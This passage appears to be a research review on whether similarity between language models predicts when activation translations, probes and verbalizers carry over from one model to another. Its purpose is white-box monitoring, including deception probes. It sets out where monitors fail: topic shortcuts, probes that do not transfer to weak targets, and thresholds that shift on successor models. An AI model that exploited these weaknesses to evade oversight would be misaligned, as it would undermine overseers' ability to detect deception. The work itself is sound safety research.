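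Gorbett and Jana repeated the MMLU test with activations from other depths to find out where this compatibility arises. Accuracy was 0% in both directions a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the models. One layer before the last, it was 67% from Qwen to Llama but still 0% from Llama to Qwen. At the last layer, it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that compatibility is confined to the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

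The experiment may not support that conclusion. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the translated activations with the receiver's output head, but don't mention running the receiver's remaining layers first. If they skipped those layers, even a perfect translation of a middle layer could have failed, because the head is designed for last-layer activations. They also report that the map fitted its training data to machine precision at every depth. A linear map from about 4,000 inputs is very unlikely to fit 1.55 million pairs of activations exactly, so this figure probably describes how accurately the software solved the equations.

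Other researchers have successfully handed over a state from the middle of one model to the middle of another. Chen and colleagues did this within model families, and Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did it between two architectures in *NinaXander*. They joined Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. Conditions were favourable because the two models share the same tokenizer, depth, width and pretraining data.

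Their adapter encodes both models' activations in a shared space and decodes them. They trained it to reconstruct each model's activations and to give the two models similar codes for the same token. They did not train it on the combined model's answers, which rules out the shortcut of fitting the adapter to the task loss. The table gives the adapter's R² for the receiver's activations and the combined model's accuracy on the science question sets ARC-Easy and SciQ. RWKV alone scored 61.8% and 67.0%, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and 81.0%, and guessing would score about 25%.

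| Direction | Layers run by sender | R² | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV → Pythia | 5 | 0.570 | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| RWKV → Pythia | 9 | 0.555 | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| RWKV → Pythia | 17 | 0.575 | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| RWKV → Pythia | 25 | 0.567 | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Pythia → RWKV | 5 | 0.552 | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| Pythia → RWKV | 9 | 0.517 | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Pythia → RWKV | 17 | 0.604 | 57.5% | 68.0% |
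| Pythia → RWKV | 25 | 0.608 | 59.6% | 69.9% |

Every combination did far better than guessing, although raw CKA between corresponding layers averaged only 0.05, low enough that choosing models by CKA would have ruled out this pair.

It is less clear that the receiver used anything the sender had computed. When Kotama and colleagues sent the output of Pythia's first five layers directly to Pythia's output head, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 26.8%. Running RWKV's remaining 27 layers on the translated state raised it to 62.2%, so RWKV could continue from that state. But RWKV scores about the same when given the question itself, and after five layers the state may hold little more than the words of the question. After 25 layers of Pythia, running RWKV's last seven layers gave 59.6%, not significantly better than the 57.5% from skipping them.

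The adapter also worked poorly outside its training data, 2,075 short instruction texts. On Wikipedia text, the better of the two combinations that switch after five layers had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 45, compared with 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia. A plain linear map fitted on Wikipedia text lowered it to 22. A monitor that reads through an adapter could lose accuracy in the same way when the target processes text unlike the adapter's training data.

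### Does a better translation lead to more use?

In the NinaXander experiment, R² barely predicted accuracy. Across the eight combinations in the table, Kendall's tau between the two is 0.04 for ARC-Easy and 0.21 for SciQ. In translation from RWKV to Pythia, R² stayed close to 0.57 while accuracy on SciQ fell from 70.9% to 51.1%. Replacing the adapter with a linear map lowered R² slightly in both directions, but accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points from RWKV to Pythia and hardly changed from Pythia to RWKV.

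Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found a much wider gap between the two. They gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same 396 questions, each of which came with a passage of context and required combining several facts. They then used a linear map to translate the smaller model's activations from two-thirds of the way through its layers, and inserted the result at the same relative depth in the larger model. The map fit well, with an R² of 0.88 and a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the receiver's activations. The table shows how often the receiver's output contained the correct answer.

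| What the receiver worked from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and context only | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| The question and a text written by the sender | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations only | 0.3% |
| Translated activations only, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
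| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

Adding the translated activations raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.3. This part of the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit. Zhang and Xin used an injection strength of 0.01, so the addition changed the receiver's activations by at most about 1%. The sender was also the smaller model and was given the same question and context as the receiver. Its written text did not help either, so it may have had nothing useful to pass on.

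The results for full replacement are more informative, because they show that the receiver could not continue from the translated state. A cosine of 0.97 is weaker evidence of a good translation than it sounds. Suppose a component that is the same for all tokens makes up 95% of every activation's squared length. A translation that always returned this component would have a cosine of √0.95, about 0.97, with the true activation but contain no information about the text. In NinaXander's shared space, a constant component made up 65% of the squared length and raised the correlation between the two models' codes from 0.90 to 0.97.

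The R² of 0.88 suggests that Zhang and Xin's map captured more than a constant. But the receiver's activations had a typical length of 69, so even after rescaling, a cosine of 0.97 leaves an error of length about 16, which can obscure smaller differences between texts.

They may also have made the failure worse by scaling all activations to the same length when fitting the map, since the first token's activation is often far larger than the others. Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing the activation at the first position disrupted the receiver's attention for the rest of its output. Chen and colleagues stitched two other Pythia models with only a 27% increase in prediction error, so a linear map between Pythia models does not have to fail this badly.

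Cárdenas Piepereit tested similarity, translation and use on the same four models: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. For each of 20 new questions, a small network translated the sender's activation into the receiver's space. The test was whether the closest of the receiver's own 20 activations to the translated one belonged to the same question, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. It did 45% of the time from Qwen2 to Phi-3, 50% from Qwen2 to Mistral and 45% from Phi-3 to Mistral. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the result was no better than chance.

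The three successful pairs went on to an injection test. The receiver received only the prompt "Answer:", with the translated activation replacing its own at the last token, and generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the activation of this text was closer to the receiver's activation for the injected question than to its activations for the other 19 questions. Phi-3 succeeded in 23.3% of trials with Qwen2's activation and in 0% of control trials, which used a different question's activation. Mistral succeeded in 0% of trials with either sender and in 3.3% of control trials.

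The positive result is based on seven successes in 30 trials, with a confidence interval from 10% to 40%. The corrected p-value is 0.047, but the calculation treats the trials as independent when they were ten questions with three random seeds each. The successes were also modest. After an injection of "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, which matches only the general subject of the question.

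Raw CKA would have been a mixed predictor of whether translation worked. The pair whose translation failed, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, scored only about 0.01, while the pairs whose translation worked scored 0.16 to 0.42. But untrained copies of the same two models scored about 0.8, higher than any of these pairs. The mutual nearest-neighbour score would not have predicted the failure, since it was 0.18 to 0.30 for this pair and 0.19 to 0.43 for the successful ones. One failed pair and 20 test questions are too little evidence to prefer either measure.

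### Would a trained monitor fail too?

Representational similarity, translation quality and a model's use of the translated state can diverge almost completely. RWKV and Pythia could finish each other's computations despite a CKA of only 0.05, while the two smaller Pythia models could not despite a cosine of 0.97. Developers therefore have to test directly whether a monitor can use a target's activations.

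A failed injection is still only weak evidence that a monitor trained to read such activations would fail too. In these experiments the receiver stayed frozen, so the translated activation had to resemble its own closely enough for the later layers to work normally. A trained verbalizer doesn't need that resemblance, because it can learn what unfamiliar activations mean. The activations translated for Mistral identified the right question about half the time, so the information was there, but Mistral did not use it, though training might have taught it to.

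The failure with FLAN-T5 is more worrying, because the translation lost the information. FLAN-T5 might still be able to learn to read Qwen2, since a monitor only has to extract the relevant information from the target's activations, not reproduce the activations it would have computed itself.

However, training a monitor on correct answers is also a form of task loss matching, and it can succeed by the same shortcut. If all the deceptive examples in the training data are about money, the monitor can learn to report deception whenever the target's state represents money. It would then score well on similar test data, just as the colour patches scored 100% with a digit classifier. To rule this out, a developer needs test cases in which the topic doesn't predict deception, such as honest statements about money and deceptive ones about something else.

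## Does a probe trained on one model work on another, and does similarity predict when?

Transferring a probe from the model that supplies it (the source) to a target model requires less of the translation between their activations than stitching does, because the translation only has to preserve one property of the target's activations. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between model families using linear maps fitted on thousands of paired texts. Other researchers have transferred probes without fitting a map, or applied them unchanged to a model's successors.

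### Angles to shared examples

Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid the problem of arbitrary axes by describing each activation through its position among a set of shared examples. To move a probe this way, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose k texts, called anchors, and run both models on them.
2. For any other text, compute the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation in the same model. These k angles, always in the same order, replace the activation.
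3. Train the probe on the source's angles, using labelled examples.
4. Compute the target's angles for each text to be monitored, and apply the probe unchanged.

For a text x with activation h(x) and anchors a₁ to a_k, the new description is

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(a_k))], with θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Suppose the anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the source model, and a new text has (3, 4). Its angles to the anchors are about 53° and 37°. If the target is the same model with its activations rotated by 90°, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the text becomes (−4, 3), but the angles do not change. Unlike a probe trained on the raw activations, a probe trained on these angles therefore works on both models.

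The method does not correct for stretching. If the target instead stored the first number at ten times the size, the text would become (30, 4) and its angles would be about 8° and 82°. A fitted linear map could undo that change. Relative representations depend on the two models arranging texts in a similar way. CKA roughly measures this similarity, so it might predict when the method works.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the need to match layers between models by joining the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector, which has 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. They then compute the angles between these vectors. Because they don't rescale the layers first, layers with larger activations influence the angles more. The probe is a logistic regression on 300 or 600 angles. A new target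 requires one pass over the anchors and no labels.

### How well the probes transferred

Bakker and Louizos tested probes for three kinds of property. On trivia questions, the probe read the activation just before the model answered and predicted which option was correct. On safety prompts, it read the model's response and predicted whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label it unsafe. On mathematics problems, it used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

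The trivia and safety tests used the chat versions of six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives AUROC, and its trivia rows cover two-option questions. The last column uses a single source for each target, chosen by that source's record on other models.

| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, average source | Anchored probe, chosen source |
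|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles reduced the probe's performance little or not at all when it was tested on the model it was trained on. Moving the probe to another model also barely reduced performance on MMLU and SciQ, but reduced it a lot on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails.

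An ordinary probe can fail to transfer even between models of the same width, as we would expect if each model's axes are arbitrary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe from one runs on the other without adjustment. Between these two models, ordinary probes averaged 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety, while anchored probes averaged 0.940 on trivia.

AUROC understates how much performance drops in transfer for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails responses on the model they were trained on and 55% on another model. Choosing the source model raised the 55% to 64%. On Toxic-chat, the share caught fell from 66% to 48%, or to 53% with a chosen source model.

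### Weak targets

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Every probe moved to it scored near chance, with an average of 0.464, although a probe trained on that model did well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six at answering the questions, at 55.8%. Across 36 combinations of target and trivia test, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well other models' probes worked on it. Bakker and Louizos note that accuracy cannot be used to predict transfer without labels, because measuring it requires the correct answers.

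The transferred probes may mostly read the answer the target is about to give. Probes trained to predict that answer, right or wrong, scored 0.970 or above on every trivia test after transfer. When the correct option is equally often A and B, a probe that only repeated the target's answer would have an AUROC equal to the target's accuracy. Averaged over the six models, that would be 0.874 on MMLU and 0.688 on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, it would be 0.558. A probe that also measured how strongly the target favoured its answer could do better.

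The results for probes trained on SciQ also fit this explanation. On TruthfulQA, these probes scored 0.740 in the same model and 0.745 in another, so changing the model did not lower their score. Probes trained on TruthfulQA itself score higher within a model, which seems to come from something specific to that dataset that doesn't carry over to another model.

If so, the results on MMLU and SciQ are less useful for oversight than they look, because a monitor that repeats the target's answer fails exactly when the target is wrong. Scoring the probes only on questions the target gets wrong would show whether this is the case. The upcoming answer also transfers almost perfectly, which supports the prediction from Murphy and Brostow's work that the target's next word should be readable across model families.

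Transfer can also work in only one direction. On a larger set of two-option MMLU questions, a probe from Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.948 on Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 0.960 scored by the 70B model's own probe. The 70B model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model, compared with 0.682 for the 1B model's own probe. A symmetric similarity score cannot predict both results. Where this asymmetry holds, a developer could collect labels on a small model and monitor a large one.

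Some probes fail to transfer even when the target model contains the information they are meant to detect. On mathematics, the chosen probes scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from outside the group used to develop them, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Transferred trivia probes averaged 0.944 on the same model, so a developer can't assume that a pair of models that works for one property will work for another.

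### Choosing a source by its record

When several labelled models are available, a developer can choose a probe for a new target without using the target's labels. The developer tests each labelled model's probe on the others and keeps the one with the best average score. Bakker and Louizos call this source calibration. For example, if model A's probe scores 0.80 on B and 0.90 on C, its average is 0.85, and the developer uses it on the target only if neither B's probe nor C's has a higher average.

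Calibration raised AUROC by 0.053 on BeaverTails, 0.020 on Toxic-chat and 0.028 on mathematics. The BeaverTails gain is uncertain because the calibrated score has a standard error of 0.046. On TruthfulQA the gain was under 0.01, since no choice of source could help with Llama-3.2-3B.

Calibration works because probes from some source models transfer poorly to most targets. In the safety tests, Mistral-7B's probes averaged 0.664 on other models, while Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 0.876. Family mattered much less, with pairs from the same family averaging 0.849 and other pairs 0.808. Pairs of similar size did no better than pairs of different sizes. Calibration uses no information about the target, so it does not depend on how similar the two models are. When several labelled models are available, a similarity score is worth computing only if it improves on calibration.

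### Does anchor geometry predict transfer?

Bakker and Louizos tested this directly on the two safety datasets. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the angles among the 600 anchors in one model matched those in the other, then compared this match with how well probes transferred between the two. The six models form 15 pairs, and testing each pair on both datasets with three random seeds gives 90 cases.

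Neither agreement nor CKA reliably predicted transfer. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.146 with AUROC averaged over both directions of transfer, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.256. Its correlation with the share of above-chance performance retained after transfer was 0.208 overall, 0.224 on BeaverTails and −0.015 on Toxic-chat. The paper concludes that none of these scores can forecast an individual transfer without labels.

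In another experiment with a similar result, they hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between two models from their angles alone. On Toxic-chat, this recovered 46.8% of the matches for two pairs of models from the same family and 5.3% for two pairs from different families, compared with under 0.2% for random matching. The geometry was therefore much more similar within families. But with the true matches restored, probes scored 0.823 within families and 0.846 across them. On BeaverTails, both matching and probes did better within families.

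This is the most direct evidence so far on whether similarity predicts probe transfer, and it is mostly negative, but it is not conclusive because the transfer scores were noisy. Each test set had 200 responses, and on BeaverTails only 2% to 12% of a model's responses were unsafe, so some scores depended on about four unsafe examples. Such noise pushes any correlation towards zero. Averaging the two directions also hides cases such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on BeaverTails, where transfer scored 0.829 one way and 0.429 the other. If the CKA scores were raw scores computed on the 200 validation texts, chance similarity could have obscured real differences between pairs.

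A simpler statistic, the distance from a new text to its nearest anchor, was no better as a general predictor. Probes did worse when moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat than the reverse, and Toxic-chat texts were farther from the BeaverTails anchors. But across all cases, distance was only moderately associated with probe performance.

### Deception probes and the length of the prompt

In *Rift* (2026), Nyoma applied the same method to lying, which is closer to what an overseer wants to detect. Three models from different families, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, each answered 24 factual questions honestly and then falsely under a role-play instruction. Nyoma took activations from one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, described them by their cosines to 48 neutral anchors, and trained a probe to separate lies from honest answers. When the probe was trained on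 one model and tested on another, AUROC averaged 0.933 across the six ordered pairs. When it was trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the cross-family average was 0.821.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer AUROC between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but it fell sharply for pairs involving Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma treats the results for that model as unresolved.

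A larger problem, which matching the length does not fix, is that every lie followed an instruction to lie, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Any model that has read the prompt will represent the difference between "answer this question" and "play a character who is wrong", and a classifier that saw only the words could probably tell them apart too. The change from role-play to bluffing makes this harder but does not rule it out, because both prompts ask for something false. These results are therefore weak evidence that a probe for unprompted deception would transfer. Nyoma did not compare transfer with any measure of similarity between the models, and three pairs would be too few to show a trend.

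### Translating the target's activations first

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, keep the probe in its own model's space and translate the target's activations into it. For each layer of the probe's model, their method, MATCHA, takes a weighted mix of all the target's layers, with weights that depend on the text, and converts the mix with a small network. They fitted one translation for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using about 1,000 instruction prompts.

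The transferred probes predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. The table compares MATCHA with other ways of pairing layers, for the six ordered pairs of models with equal depth. The middle column shows how often a translated activation was closer to the other model's activation for the same text than to that model's activation for any other text.

| Layer pairing | Correct text closest | Probe AUROC |
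|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (MATCHA) | 83% | 0.683 |
| Equal relative depth | 73% | 0.646 |
| Counting back from the last layer | 72% | 0.647 |
| Weights from CKA | 54% | 0.549 |
| Equal relative depth, separate linear maps | 54% | 0.589 |
| Optimal transport, which also matches features | 3% | 0.642 |

MATCHA did best on both, but probes did not always need an accurate translation to work. They worked about as well through optimal transport as through the translations that paired layers by depth, even though optimal transport almost never identified the right text. A probe uses only one direction, which a translation can preserve while losing most of what distinguishes individual texts.

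Choosing layers by CKA gave the worst probes, here and in the other two groups of pairs. This may be due to how Sudakov and colleagues turned the scores into weights, rather than to CKA being a poor guide to which layer to read. They used a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. Without further sharpening, a layer with a CKA of 0.9 gets only e^0.6, or about 1.8, times the weight of a layer with a CKA of 0.3. The translation would then blend nearly all the target's layers, including dissimilar ones that had correctly received low scores. Using only the highest-scoring layer would be a fairer test of CKA.

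These averages compare methods, not pairs of models, so they do not show whether probes transferred better between more similar models. MATCHA's translations matched the right texts better than those made by pairing layers of equal depth, and its advantage was largest between models from different families. This suggests equal depth is a poorer guide to matching layers across families than within them.

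### Successors of one base model

A probe may work without translation on models from the same lineage, because further training starts from the same axes. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, to tell whether an answer was faithful to the text or image it was about. They used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. Head scores in base models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those in versions adapted to images by further training, when the test data were comparable. With different data, scores for Vicuna-7B and its descendants still correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, while those for Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08.

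Choi and colleagues also compared the models' weights, which gives a kind of similarity score. The average difference was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Both comparisons match heads by their position in the layer, but that position is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Mistral could therefore contain heads much like Vicuna's in different places. The results show that training preserves the role of each head, but they are weaker evidence that unrelated models lack equivalent heads. Like the raw dot product, weight distance detects common descent well but provides little information about models that don't share it.

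In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. The probes separate unsafe from safe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which even the safe ones contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt they had not seen in training.

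The safety direction is the mean difference between the representations of unsafe and safe prompts. The table shows how far this direction rotated in each successor model and how much better or worse the base model's probe performed there.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: turn | Chat: change | Chat: turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
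| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The probes stayed accurate even though the direction rotated by 17° to 35°. On OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts, scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Retraining would have helped only slightly. On XSTest, probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones.

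A probe can still work after the safety direction turns because it measures differences only along its own direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the probe reads only the first, and the difference between unsafe and safe prompts is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in the successor. The safety direction has turned by 30°, but the probe's scores for the two classes are still 2 apart. If the difference had kept its length while turning, the gap would have shrunk to 2 × cos 30°, or 1.73, which is 87% of the original. Tsatsos estimates that the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than would be expected from the angles alone.

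Tsatsos concludes that the size of the turn does not predict the change in accuracy. The XSTest data are less clear. Across the eight successors, Kendall's tau between the angle and the change in accuracy is −0.71, so larger turns tended to go with worse results. But seven of the eight changes are within their margins of error, and tau is only −0.04 on OR-Bench and −0.11 for the share of separation kept on XSTest. Chat versions turned less and were also easier to separate, which could produce the XSTest pattern by itself. The angle therefore has no established value as a predictor, and the losses were so small that there was little to predict.

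Bakker and Louizos got less favourable results after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on only 256 or 512 examples that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC. The training targeted the same distinction that the probes detect, which may matter more than the amount of training. Bakker and Louizos also averaged over six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer using the training prompts.

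Anchored probes that combined all six layers lost at most 0.042 in the same test. Anchored probes on single layers lost up to 0.130, more than ordinary probes did, so combining layers may have prevented the larger losses, rather than the anchors. Testing an ordinary probe on all six layers together would show which explanation is right.

### What the words alone give away

A probe that responds only to a prompt's wording will transfer between any two models that represent wording similarly, so successful transfer alone is not evidence that a probe detects more than wording. Tsatsos tested this by training a classifier on short strings of characters from the prompts. On XSTest, it scored 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, it scored 0.640, while the probes scored from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B, an advantage of only 0.03, to 0.840. The probes detect more than keywords, but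 how much more depends on the test.

The same caution applies to Bakker and Louizos's safety probes. Their labels came from Llama Guard, whose only input is the conversation, so the text already contained everything needed to predict a label. These probes could replace a text classifier and use less compute, but their transfer does not show that a probe for something missing from the target's output would transfer too.

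A probe's threshold can fail on a new model even when its AUROC does not drop. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. AUROC does not measure this shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer who reuses a probe on a successor model therefore has to reset the threshold, which requires at least a sample of the successor's activations on known benign prompts.

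## Does similarity forecast how well one language model can explain another's activations?

A verbalizer has to recover more of an activation's content than a probe, which detects only one property. Differences between the monitor and the target should therefore reduce a verbalizer's performance more than a probe's, leaving more variation for a similarity score to predict.

### How verbalizers learn to read

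The simplest verbalizer is an untrained copy of the target. SelfIE (2024) prompts the copy to define a word but replaces the word's vector with an activation. This can work only if the activation resembles the vectors the copy normally processes. LatentQA, proposed by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt in the same year, adds training. They gave a model instructions such as "act like a pirate", stored its activations during conversations, and trained a copy to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations.

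Karvonen and colleagues kept these questions and added two other tasks. In one, the verbalizer answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the other, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it receives. At each placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, they replace the verbalizer's own activation h with

h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the target's activation. If h has length 10 and v has length 300, v enters with length 10, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar scale. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target shares the target's axes, so it doesn't have to learn a translation before it can learn to read.

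Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, need no questions or labels. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The reward depends on how well the result ĥ matches the original h. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write it as

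reward = −2 (1 − cos(h, ĥ)).

A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original activation gets a reward of −0.2, and an unrelated vector gets about −2. Reinforcement learning compares several descriptions of the same activation and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer being read, followed by a learned affine map. Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step. The standard design therefore uses copies of the target to read its activations.

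A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still explain it poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier verbalizer by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

### Five explainers for one target

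Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether similarity predicts how well one model can explain another. They trained five models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to explain Llama-3.1-8B and compared the results with each model's similarity to the target.

The training examples were features from sparse autoencoders, which are directions in the target's activations that respond to a recognizable kind of text. The researchers inserted each direction into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word's vector, and trained the explainer to produce an existing description of the feature, such as "city names". For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B, they also trained a linear projection for each target layer to convert that layer's vectors into inputs for the explainer.

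They then tested the explainers on held-out features, on full activations from web text, and on differences between the activations for two sentences about different subjects. The explainers had trained only on features, so the other two kinds of input were new to them. For the held-out features, a judge model compared each new description with the existing one. The other scores come from a simulator, a model that reads the description and predicts how strongly the direction will respond to each token of a text. This score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100.

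| Explainer | Dot-product similarity | Features, judged | Features, simulated | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (target's copy) | same model | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
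| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | not reported | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Most similar training feature | none | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | same model | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Four of the explainers have a similarity score and are not the target itself. For their order by similarity and their order by performance, Spearman's rank correlation is

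ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an explainer's two ranks and n is the number of explainers. With n = 4, the denominator is 60. On full activations and on differences, the orders match exactly, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1.0. On judged features, Llama-3-8B and the Instruct model swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. On simulated features, the 70B model moves from third to first and pushes the other two Llama models down one place each. Σd² is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ρ is 0.4.

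Li and colleagues conclude that similarity predicts how well a model can explain the target, but four explainers are very little evidence for that. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. A correlation of at least 0.8 has a 1 in 6 chance, and one of at least 0.4 has a 3 in 8 chance. Agreement between columns adds little, because every column has the same four models. Two results depart from perfect order. The swap on judged features is a negligible difference of 0.1 points. The 70B model's lead of 2.5 points over the Instruct model on simulated features is harder to dismiss, because both scores have standard errors of only 0.7.

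Model family predicts almost the same order as similarity. Ranking the target's lineage first, then other Llama models, then everything else would have put the 8B Llama models first, the 70B model next and Qwen last. Similarity adds only a prediction of whether Llama-3-8B or the Instruct model would do better. That prediction was correct on full activations, where the better model scored 49.3 and the other 46.9.

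The similarity scores for the 70B model and Qwen are also not comparable. Li and colleagues fitted a linear translation to the 70B model before measuring its similarity, but they compared Qwen's activations with the target's directly. Qwen's 0.1% therefore shows only that the two models' axes are unrelated, and a fitted translation would probably have raised it, perhaps above 21.5%. The similarity formula also pairs layers by number, so it compares the middle layer of the 8B model with a layer only a fifth of the way through the 70B model, which may have lowered the 70B model's score. Their second measure, which checks whether the same feature directions respond to the same tokens in both models, ranks the models in the same order but also depends on the models' axes.

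In a smaller replication with Gemma-2-9B as the target, Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on judged features when explaining itself, and its Instruct version scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the 33.1 for copying the description of a similar training feature. The family pattern held, since both Gemma models scored higher than Llama. But any sensible similarity score would rank Gemma-2-9B as the closest match to itself, and it scored almost 14 points below the Instruct version. Li and colleagues attribute this to abilities the Instruct version gained from further training. The ability to write a good description evidently mattered more than a slightly closer match, although the Instruct version had no such advantage for the Llama target.

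### Changing the alignment and keeping the model

The two versions of the 70B explainer provide better evidence, because they differ in alignment while family, size and knowledge stay fixed. One version's projection started from random numbers, while Li and colleagues first trained the other's on ordinary web text, without descriptions, to bring the target's activations as close as possible to the 70B model's own. This training raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, on differences from 12.2 to 20.6 and on judged features from 63.9 to 74.1.

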